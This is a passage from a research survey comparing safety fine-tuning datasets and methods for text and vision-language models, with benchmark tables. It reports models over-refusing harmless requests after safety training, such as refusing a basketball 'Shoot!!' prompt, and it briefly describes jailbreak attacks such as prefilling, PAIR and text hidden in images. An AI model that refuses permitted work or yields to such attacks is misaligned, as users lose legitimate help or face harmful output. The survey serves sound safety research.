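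Simple instructions worked best. Instructions to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing led to more harmful answers. Keeping the traces in the refusals also mattered, as it did for the reasoning models trained on STAR-1. Without them, R1-7B's safety average worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% (lower is safer), although Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer.

Llama Guard both filtered ThinkSafe's data and scored the trained models, the same circularity as in SafeChain. Filtering with WildGuard instead barely changed the results, so the gains don't depend on the filter and the judge sharing errors. ThinkSafe may fail on a model with no safety training, because it might have no refusals to draw out.

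### Correcting the model token by token

ThinkSafe's answers are fixed before training starts, so as the model changes, they gradually stop matching what it would write. SFT also gives every token equal weight. Fu and colleagues argue that this contributes to the safety tax even when a model learns from its own answers.

Their method, OPSA, uses on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has just written, and in self-distillation the teacher is a copy of the same model. The copy stays frozen and receives an extra instruction. The loss can be written as

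$$L(\theta)=\sum_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{0}(\cdot\mid c_x,x,y_{<k})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\Big)$$

For each prompt $x$, the model in training generates a response $y$. At each position $k$, the frozen copy $p_0$ computes its own probabilities for the next token from the instruction $c_x$, the prompt and the response so far. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these. The instruction, which only the copy receives, is to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help if it is harmless.

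Suppose the model has just started its answer to the Jane Smith prompt. It gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the instructed copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence is $0.1\log(0.1/0.8)+0.9\log(0.9/0.2)\approx 1.15$. At a later position where the two give the same probabilities, the divergence is 0 and the model learns nothing. The loss is therefore concentrated where the instruction would change the response.

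These places tend to come early in the response. In 500 responses from Qwen3-0.6B, the difference between the instructed copy and the original model peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. It was large for words such as "Sure" and "Here". *EOPSA* (2026), a follow-up, found that about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the loss. It also found that the copy's corrections become unreliable once the response has gone wrong, so it trains only on tokens that matter for safety.

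Researchers can also reverse the KL divergence. The form above penalises a model for giving low probability to something the copy would write, while the reverse form penalises it for writing something the copy would be unlikely to write. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which gives the copy a written policy, uses the reverse form to discourage responses that break the policy. Fu and colleagues used an equal mixture of the two forms in their main experiments, because the form above alone reduced harmful answers further but caused more over-refusal.

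#### Choosing the instruction

A copy that ignores its instruction has nothing to teach. Fu and colleagues therefore measure the teacher flip rate of each candidate instruction $c$ before training:

$$\text{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with it}}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}$$

They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and picked three, with low, medium and high flip rates, for a training comparison. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over training sets with different amounts of harmless data.

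| Instruction | Flip rate | ASR on HarmBench after training | Refusals of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, one sentence | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Firm, forbids academic or hypothetical answers | 71.3% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Strict, also forbids a safer version | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |

A higher flip rate also meant fewer harmful answers for the other two models. Over-refusal rose as well, although Fu and colleagues report no such increase. In their figures, all three models refused adversarial benign prompts much more often with the two stronger instructions than with the mild one. The flip rate is measured only on harmful prompts, so developers who rely on it alone may choose an instruction that makes a model too cautious.

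#### Results on the same prompts

Fu and colleagues trained five models on SafeChain's 40,000 prompts with each method, updating all parameters. The table gives averages over the five models. Over-refusal combines XSTest and WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, and accuracy covers mathematics, science and coding.

| Training | ASR | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
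| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

Switching from SafeChain's answers to the model's own brought most of the safety improvement but recovered only one point of reasoning. Changing the training method recovered another three points, which nearly eliminated the average safety tax. But ThinkSafe had a lower ASR than OPSA for Qwen3-8B (1.1% compared with 1.9%), and for Qwen3-1.7B it refused fewer adversarial benign prompts (7.6% compared with 20.8%). The two methods also differ in more than the loss, since OPSA's copy was instructed to help with harmless prompts and ThinkSafe's model was not.

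ThinkSafe made models safer in the experiments by Fu and colleagues than in its own paper, but it also weakened their reasoning more. This is probably because Lee and colleagues updated only small add-on modules in the ThinkSafe paper. With that lighter training, Qwen3-0.6B had an attack success rate of 37.4%, and its GSM8K score barely changed. With full fine-tuning, it had an attack success rate of 19.0%, but its GSM8K score fell from 79.1% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, where the problem is harder to see. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the Qwen3-8B model trained with ThinkSafe refused 1.3% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 14.9% of the adversarial benign prompts.

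Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B and found a smaller advantage. Self-distillation's safety average was 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for ThinkSafe, and its reasoning accuracy was 1.7 points higher than ThinkSafe's. It took 37.2 hours to train, while ThinkSafe took about three hours including data generation. A ThinkSafe variant that matched the original model's full token probabilities on harmless prompts took 3.5 hours and had a safety average of 26.4%, with nearly the same reasoning accuracy as self-distillation. Lee and colleagues used a simple refusal instruction and did not search for a better one, which may have limited self-distillation's results.

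OPSA's clearest advantage against attacks was on prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's response. With OPSA, no prefilling attack succeeded against two of the Qwen3 models. The PAIR attack, however, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe for three of the five models.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no training answers, only prompts and a reward. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared RL with SFT partly because they found SFT unreliable. They measured safety on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, using a reward model to score the answers from 0 to 1. Training on STAR-1 raised R1-7B's score by 0.39 but that of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, but R1-7B overtook it.

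Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits R1-7B because DeepSeek-R1 wrote both STAR-1's answers and the text used to train R1-7B to reason. R1-7B did predict STAR-1's text better than Granite did. If they are right, a dataset that works well on one family of models may do little for another.

Reinforcement learning used STAR-1's prompts without its answers, and a general preference model supplied the rewards. The table includes AIR-Bench, which measures refusals of harmful requests on the same scale, and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. R2D-R1 is another safety dataset with reasoning traces.

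| Training | R1-7B: AttaQ | R1-7B: AIR-Bench | R1-7B: AIME | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

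RL did best on every measure in the table, but its lead over SFT on STAR-1 was much smaller than STAR-1's lead over SafeChain. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.7-point difference for R1-7B is less than one problem. Neither safety test measures over-refusal. This is a serious gap because RL on STAR-1's prompts can reward a model for refusing everything.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw this happen. When they trained a model on harmful prompts alone, its reward rose almost to the maximum, its responses became much shorter, and it started refusing harmless requests. Their recipe, TARS, avoids this in three stages:

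1. Briefly fine-tune a chat model on DeepSeek-R1's traces for 1,000 harmful prompts. The traces need not all be safe, because this stage only teaches the model the format and gives it varied ways to reason.
2. Assemble 2,000 prompts for RL: harmful ones, ordinary harmless ones, and benign look-alikes from OR-Bench.
3. Reward answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to the other prompts for helpfulness. A response without a properly marked trace gets no reward.

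The safety reward comes from OpenAI's moderation service. An answer gets 1 if its highest harm score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. This is a weak point because the service missed much of the harm in Souly and colleagues' data.

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with SFT, preference training and RL without reasoning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering XSTest's harmless questions. In responses with a complete trace, it withstood 94.5% of PAIR attacks, compared with 73.0% for SFT. RL without reasoning also had a better overall balance than SFT with reasoning. However, the SFT models learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and the RL models from their own, so these results don't separate the effect of who wrote the answers from that of the training method.

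### Refusals and safe completions

OPSA's strict instruction forbids the model from offering even a safer version of what the user asked for. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction with safe completions, which give whatever help is safe. Yuan and colleagues consider refusal training brittle. In their example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It had learned to respond to the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the details of the answer.

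To compare safe-completion training with refusal training, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the style of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, which a model sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the information could serve either purpose). Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for the other two groups, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activities. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than those of the refusal-trained version.

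Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and an answer with safety advice a 2. A separate test is more convincing, in which human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so they were not just checking whether the model followed it.

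The experiment changed both the SFT example answers and the RL reward, so it can't show which mattered more. It does show that a model can become more useful on sensitive topics without becoming noticeably less safe. A model can't learn to do this from a dataset of bare refusals.

### What comes from the prompts and what from the answers

When Fu and colleagues held SafeChain's prompts constant, the average attack success rate still ranged from 12.5% to 41.3%. SafeChain's poor results in earlier comparisons with STAR-1 are therefore little evidence that its prompts are bad. Much of the problem comes from its answers and the filter that selected them.

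Safety seems to depend mainly on having clear refusals to learn from, whoever wrote them. Qwen3-8B did not become safer when it trained on answers it had written without an instruction to refuse. R1-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3-1.7B's refusals, but by only 8.0 points when it trained on its own. The author mattered more for reasoning, which suffered when the refusals came from another model.

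Prompts most clearly affect over-refusal, but even this effect depends on the training method. When Kim and colleagues raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, models trained with RL became safer and refused more, while those trained with SFT or preference pairs hardly became safer.

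## What safety data has been built for vision-language models?

The harm in a request to a vision-language model can lie in the image, or in the image and text together. Safety training sets for these models therefore need suitable images, and a good test must show whether the model took the image into account.

Developers usually build a vision-language model around a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and the added training on images weakens those refusals. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024) compares LLaVA-1.5 7B with Vicuna, the chat model inside it, on the same text questions. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, and LLaVA 26.5%. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, but retraining without them lowered LLaVA's failure rate only to 22.5%.

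### Where the harm can lie

The table sorts the main test sets by the location of the harm, with variations on the earlier request for a stranger's therapy notes.

| Location of the harm | Image | Text prompt | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A clinic | "How can I steal my neighbour's therapy notes?" | VLSafe |
| Image | A page of a named patient's notes | "Type this out for me" | Part of VLSBench |
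| Writing inside the image | The request in printed words | A neutral instruction that refers to the writing | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench |
| Combination | A locked filing cabinet in a therapist's office | "How do I open this without a key?" | SIUO, part of VLSBench |
| Nowhere | A poster forbidding staff to share patient records | "What is this poster about?" | MOSSBench |

FigStep pairs 500 images, each showing a harmful request as the heading of an empty list, with the same harmless-sounding text prompt. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 categories. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the MM-SafetyBench version with 1,680 prompts, in which each image is a computer-generated picture with a harmful phrase printed underneath.

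SIUO, short for "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output", has 167 cases in nine categories. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case with a picture of a large pile of hamburgers. The user plans to eat them all within 24 hours on a live broadcast and asks for an advertising slogan. A model that writes the slogan overlooks the danger to the user.

MOSSBench tests over-refusal with 300 harmless image-question pairs, collected by hand and checked by crowdworkers. The three types are exaggerated risk, counterintuitive interpretation and negated harm, in which the image shows something dangerous along with a sign that discourages it. FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, SIUO and VLSBench contain only harmful cases, so they cannot measure over-refusal.

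### When the text gives the harm away

Many image benchmarks don't require a model to look at the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this problem visual safety information leakage. Let $J$ be a judge that labels a text prompt $T$, with or without its image $I$, as safe or unsafe. A harmful pair leaks if

$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

For a whole dataset, $R_1$ is the share of image-text pairs that the judge, Llama Guard 3 Vision, labels unsafe, and $R_2$ is the share that it labels unsafe both as a pair and as text alone. The difference $R_1-R_2$ is the share that it labels unsafe only when the image is included.

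| Dataset | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Harm visible only with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, from FigStep's creators | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40% |
| JailbreakV, plain requests | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36% |
| HarmBench, multimodal behaviors | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27% |

These figures show that many prompts leak, but they probably understate how often the image is needed. Mazeika and colleagues wrote all 110 of HarmBench's multimodal behaviors to be harmful, but the judge labelled only 34 of them unsafe. A judge that misses harm in images will find few cases where the image is needed.

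Leakage makes text-only safety training look better than it is. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on text alone and compared it with a version trained on SPA-VL's preference pairs, which include images. The text-trained model gave safe answers to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe, compared with 96.6% and 99.9% for the image-trained model. A developer who saw only these scores could reasonably conclude that a safety dataset needs no images.

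VLSBench tests the same question without leakage. Its 2,241 pairs cover six categories, and the construction had four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote harmful questions and matching image descriptions from a list of dangerous objects and situations. For existing images, a vision-language model wrote the questions.
2. GPT-4o reworded the questions to remove the harmful content. It then discarded questions that still leaked or had lost their original meaning.
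3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew the pictures for the written descriptions, with several rounds of revision.
4. A vision-language model and human reviewers removed pairs that didn't match or were safe.

In one pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes, and the text asks about getting fast results with "this equipment". On VLSBench, models trained with images did better than models trained on text alone, but Hu and colleagues did not think any of the methods solved the problem.

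### VLGuard

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public safety fine-tuning set for vision-language models. They took images from five public collections, including hateful memes, misleading advertisements and photographs with private information. The training set has 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 safe.

GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the questions and answers. Each harmful image has one question and an answer that explains the harm. Each safe image has both a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal, which stops a model from judging safe images by the picture alone. The dataset has about 3,000 examples and no reasoning traces.

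Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard and, separately, on a text-only safety set to find out whether the images were needed. Both versions were also trained on 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary examples. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse.

| Safety data | AdvBench (text) | VLGuard, harmful question about a safe image | VLGuard, harmful image | FigStep |
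|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Text only | 0.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Text-only training barely helped with images here, even when the harm was in the question. Ding and colleagues had mixed results using different text data and attaching a plain black image to each example. FigStep's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 50.0% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, but only from 38.8% to 30.6% for the newer InternVL2.5 8B. They used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, while Zong and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

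Phrase matching is well suited to detecting VLGuard's formulaic refusals, but human reviewers also saw a clear improvement. In a small blind comparison with 30 prompts of each kind, they preferred the trained 7B model's answers to the original model's for 97% of harmful images and 93% of harmful questions about safe images. For harmless questions about safe images, they preferred the trained model's answers 55% of the time, so quality had not noticeably changed.

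### What models learned from VLGuard

Models trained on VLGuard rarely refuse its own harmless questions, but they often refuse harmless questions in other tests. On MOSSBench, Ding and colleagues found that VLGuard training raised InternVL2.5's refusal rate from 5.7% to 87.3%. They suspected that the model had learned to associate images with refusal, because most of VLGuard's refusals begin the same way.

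The MSSBench benchmark pairs the same kind of instruction with different images, one that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL 7B refused 32.6% of the harmless instructions with their proper images, 42.2% with a blank white image and 17.6% with no image. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 42.5%, 48.7% and 38.0%. A blank image contains no danger, so its presence alone must have made refusal more likely. But InternVL2.5 also refused many instructions without any image, so images explain only part of its over-refusal.

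The wording of VLGuard's questions gave models another shortcut. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of the harmless questions begin with "what", and that only harmful ones begin with "share". A model can therefore often predict from the first word alone whether the training answer is a refusal. The researchers call the resulting good scores a "safety mirage".

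They tested the shortcut by rewriting VLGuard's harmless test questions to begin with "Share". The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B and includes two unlearning methods explained below. "Mixed" means VLGuard was part of the model's general training data, and "afterwards" means it was used in a separate round of fine-tuning.

| Training | Harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused, original wording | Harmless prompts refused, beginning with "Share" |
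|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard, afterwards | 0.2% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The original model refused almost nothing with either wording, so the safety training caused the sensitivity to "Share". VLGuard's test questions follow the same pattern as its training questions, so the ordinary test did not reveal this shortcut. The shortcut also makes refusals less reliable, because the model may answer a harmful request that has been reworded without changing its meaning.

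Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful content instead of teaching it to write refusals. Without refusals as training targets, the model has no reason to link opening words with them. One method, negative preference optimization (NPO), works like DPO with only the rejected half of each pair:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

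Here $x$ is a harmful training example, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. The loss falls as the model gives $x$ a lower probability than the frozen reference model does. The other method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}}=\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,v\rVert^2$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal activity at a chosen layer, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Training moves the model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. Both methods also train on VLGuard's harmless examples to preserve ordinary abilities.

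Unlearning nearly removed the effect of the opening word, but the resulting models often gave off-topic replies to harmful prompts rather than refusing. The RMU model went off-topic on 94.0% of these prompts and refused only 4.8%, while the NPO model went off-topic on 46.4% and refused 51.1%. Someone who asks a dangerous question about their own health might therefore get an irrelevant reply instead of a warning.

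The low over-refusal rates may also understate how often these models fail on harmless questions, because an off-topic reply doesn't count as a refusal. Accuracy on VQAv2, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, fell only from 78.5% to 77.0% with RMU. But VQAv2 has few harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and those are the most likely to trigger an off-topic reply.

### Adding visual reasoning

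Later datasets replace VLGuard's short refusals with explanations of what the image shows and why the request is dangerous. The comparison below covers VLGuard and three of these datasets.

| Set | Training examples | Source of images and prompts | Who wrote the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | About 3,000 | Five image collections, with questions by GPT-4V | No traces |
| MIS | About 4,000, with two images each | Language models and an image generator | InternVL2.5 78B |
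| Think in Safety (TiS) | 4,394 | VLGuard and SPA-VL | DeepSeek-R1, working from captions |
| MSR-Align | 1,000 or 11,930 | BeaverTails-V and other data from the PKU-Alignment group | r1-v or GPT-4o |

MIS (Multi-Image Safety) contains requests that refer to two images. Ding and colleagues had language models collect dangerous elements from older benchmarks and write requests involving two objects. The models then replaced the objects' names with references to the images, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated images of the objects. In one test example, images of a camera and a bedroom together suggest secret filming.

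Human reviewers and GPT-4o sorted the results. Requests whose text still showed harmful intent went into the training set and those with neutral text went into the test set, so this leakage occurs only in the training set. InternVL2.5 78B wrote the training answers, which describe both images, explain the danger and end with a safe response.

Fine-tuning InternVL2.5 8B on MIS and 500 general examples cut its ASR from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder test requests, in which neither image is harmful by itself. But all of these requests are harmful. MSSBench is a better check because it also includes safe situations. Ding and colleagues tested several versions of InternVL2.5 8B on it, including one trained on VLGuard with new answers that explain the danger. The last column is the average of the two scores. A model that answers everything or refuses everything would average 50%.

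| Training | Correct in safe situations | Correct in dangerous situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| Text-only safety data | 99.3% | 1.0% | 50.2% |
| VLGuard, original answers | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard, answers with reasoning | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
| MIS | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

The new VLGuard answers made the model much less cautious in safe situations, but it missed more dangers, so its average barely changed. For Qwen2-VL 7B, however, the average fell from 63.2% to 57.1%. The reasoning changed the balance between the two errors without making the models better at telling safe situations from dangerous ones. The model trained on MIS had the highest average but still missed 60% of the dangerous situations.

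The scores for safe situations may be a little too low. Lou and colleagues found that an automatic judge following MSSBench's instructions can mark a helpful answer as wrong if it also mentions a safety precaution. This would lower scores most for models trained to explain dangers, so Lou and colleagues used human reviewers instead.

Training on MIS caused less over-refusal on MOSSBench than training on VLGuard. InternVL2.5 refused 20.3% of the benchmark's harmless prompts after training on MIS, compared with 87.3% after VLGuard and 5.7% before any safety training.

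### Traces for reasoning models

TiS and MSR-Align are meant for vision-language models that reason before answering. Lou and colleagues found that training such models to reason often weakened their safety. LLaVA-CoT, an 11-billion-parameter reasoning model, had an attack success rate of 84.8% on FigStep, compared with 55.8% for its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision. Across the benchmarks with disguised requests, the average increase in attack success rate was about 11.5 percentage points.

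Reasoning sometimes helped when the danger lay in the combination of image and text. Kimi-VL's safety score on SIUO rose from 25.0% to 35.9% with reasoning, possibly because the longer trace gave it more chances to detect the danger. LLaVA-CoT, however, scored 10 points lower than its base model.

Lou and colleagues built TiS from selected examples in VLGuard and SPA-VL. DeepSeek-R1 can't read images, so Qwen2.5-VL 72B first captioned each one. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace from the caption, the question, the original answer and written safety rules. DeepSeek-V3 and human reviewers removed faulty traces and changed mentions of a "caption" to "image". The traces can therefore look like visual reasoning, even though DeepSeek-R1 had only the captions and couldn't use any visual detail they left out.

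The paper gives the size of TiS as 4,394 examples, but its category counts add up to only 3,417. The larger figure is probably right, because Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) counted 4,396 examples when they reused the dataset in *Safe in Its Own Words*.

Lou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT on TiS and on older image datasets.

| Training data | FigStep (ASR) | MM-SafetyBench (ASR) | SIUO (safe answers) |
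|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 72.3% | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 62.6% | 14.8% | 61.7% |
| MIS | 59.6% | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| SPA-VL | 41.8% | 43.6% | 65.3% |
| TiS | 12.2% | 8.9% | 74.9% |
| TiS without traces | 28.6% | 6.7% | 67.7% |

TiS did best overall, and much of the benefit remained without the reasoning traces, so the choice of prompts and answers mattered as well as the reasoning. The traces helped most on FigStep but slightly raised the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, where longer reasoning sometimes led the model to treat a harmful request as neutral.

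After training on TiS, LLaVA-CoT still gave unsafe answers to 12.2% of FigStep prompts. Nearly all of these answers came after a safe reasoning trace (11.8% of all prompts). Training had made the reasoning much safer but did not ensure that the answer followed from it.

*MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) resembles STAR-1, with images added. The team wrote a safety policy for each of 20 risk categories. In each trace, the model describes the relevant part of the image, applies a rule from the policy and explains its decision. MSR-Align follows STAR-1's method for filtering, with GPT-4o as the judge, and for balancing categories and sources.

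The paper gives the dataset's size as both 11,930 and 1,000, which could be the counts before and after balancing. The text lists r1-v, an open vision-language model, as the source of the traces, while a diagram lists GPT-4o. These inconsistencies make it hard to attribute the results to a particular teacher or amount of data.

After training on MSR-Align, VLM-R1, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, gave safe answers to 98.9% of BeaverTails-V's harmful test prompts, compared with 75.0% after training on BeaverTails-V itself. MM-SafetyBench is a more independent test, because MSR-Align also takes prompts from BeaverTails-V. The safe rates on MM-SafetyBench were 95.8% and 67.2%, respectively. Training on MSR-Align lowered the scores of all three tested models on MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Xia and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, even though they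 trained for 100 passes through the data, which could easily make a model refuse too often.

### Letting a vision-language model write its own traces

Yousaf and colleagues tested whether the model's own traces would cause less over-refusal than a teacher's. ThinkSafe gets such traces for text by adding an instruction to refuse, but this worked poorly for images. When LLaVA-CoT was given harmful requests from FigStep, the instruction lowered the attack success rate from 55.6% to 0.0% for requests in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for requests written in a picture.

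Two other reasoning models showed the same pattern. With the instruction, R1-OneVision's ASR was 25.3% for text requests and 39.2% for picture requests, and MiMo-VL's was 2.0% and 21.0%. The size of the gap for LLaVA-CoT is less certain, because it doesn't use its usual visual reasoning mode when there is no image. Longer instructions helped, including some that told the model to read any writing in the picture first, but the best of five still left LLaVA-CoT with an ASR of 25.2% on picture requests.

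The researchers therefore guided the trace and the answer separately. Their method, Self-Guided Safety Alignment (SGSA), has the model create each harmful training example in three steps:

1. Write a first response, with a short safety instruction added to the prompt.
2. Rewrite the trace so that it identifies the danger and concludes that the model should decline.
3. Write a refusal based on the new trace, with a specific reason and a safe alternative.

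For harmless prompts, the model answers without any added instruction. The researchers then fine-tune it on all of the examples in the ordinary way.

Each part of the guidance lowered ASR, and the last step lowered it the most. Averaged over FigStep and a small version of JailbreakV, ASR was 51.4% after training on the model's unguided responses, 40.5% with a safety instruction, 29.9% with guidance for the trace as well, and 1.7% with the full method. This fits the TiS results, in which a safe trace often came before an unsafe answer.

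### Four datasets compared on LLaVA-CoT

Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT with the same settings on VLGuard, MSR-Align, TiS and their self-guided data (SGSA). SGSA and TiS used the same 4,055 prompts, those left after the researchers cleaned TiS. ASR is again the average for FigStep and JailbreakV, and over-refusal is the average for MOSSBench and MMSafetyAware, another test with harmless images and text.

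| Training data | ASR | MMSafetyAware (over-refusal) | MOSSBench (over-refusal) | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 45.1% | 16.3% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 73.9% | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| TiS | 2.8% | 82.0% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| Self-guided (SGSA) | 1.7% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

All four datasets made the model much safer on harmful prompts but greatly increased over-refusal. TiS cut ASR from 58.1% to 2.8% but raised over-refusal from 30.7% to 71.7%. VLGuard had the lowest ASR, at 0.5%, and the most over-refusal. The paper's text gives this over-refusal rate as 97.4%, but the scores in its table average 93.2%.

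General tests of visual ability would not have revealed this problem, since average accuracy on five of them was 61.5% before safety training and 61.1% after TiS. In one harmless example, the picture shows a basketball game, and the prompt asks whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. The TiS model recognised the sporting meaning in its trace but still refused because the word could also be violent.

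SGSA had lower ASR and less over-refusal than TiS, but most of the difference in over-refusal came from MMSafetyAware. In that test, the model has to classify whether a sentence is safe in the context of an image, so the test measures classification more directly than willingness to help. Even the original model was wrong 45.1% of the time. On MOSSBench, which uses ordinary requests, SGSA's advantage over TiS was only 7 percentage points, and the model with SGSA still refused more than three times as often as before safety training.

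SGSA was also worse than TiS on one of MOSSBench's three types. It refused 71.8% of the negated-harm prompts, compared with 62.0% for TiS, so it often overlooked signs that discouraged the danger shown in the picture. It refused fewer prompts than TiS on the other two types, exaggerated risk (48.0% vs. 66.0%) and counterintuitive interpretation (43.0% vs. 56.0%).

SGSA and TiS use the same prompts, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the traces, because SGSA's refusals also include a safe alternative and its harmless examples contain the model's natural answers. Either difference could reduce over-refusal. R1-OneVision again refused fewer harmless prompts with SGSA than with TiS (58.7% compared with 69.5%), but its attack success rate was slightly higher (2.6% compared with 1.3%).

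The ranking of the older datasets is also uncertain. Yousaf and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.0% on FigStep for LLaVA-CoT trained on VLGuard, while Lou and colleagues measured 62.6%. The two teams report very similar training settings and similar results for the original model, so these don't explain the difference.

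## How much of a training mix should be safety data?

Most of the experiments described so far train a finished model on safety examples. A developer building a new model has to combine those examples with mathematics, code, chat and other material, and decide how much of each to use. Few developers publish their share of safety data, and the published shares differ by a factor of several hundred.

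### What developers disclose

Tülu 3, a 2024 post-training project from the Allen Institute for AI, found that safety data had little effect on a model's other skills. If this were true in general, developers could add as many safety examples as they needed without weakening those skills much.

Three safety datasets make up 3.8% of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues took 40,002 examples from WildJailbreak, 36,673 from WildGuardMix and 9,549 from CoCoNot. Olmo 3 reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 generated new reasoning traces and answers for them.

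NVIDIA used far less safety data for the 30-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It included 4,000 safety examples, taken from the data for an earlier NVIDIA model, to teach the new model to refuse unsafe requests. The prompts came from Nemotron Content Safety v2, Gretel Safety Alignment v1, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. The paper's counts for all subjects add up to about 26.6 million examples, so roughly one in 6,650 is a safety example.

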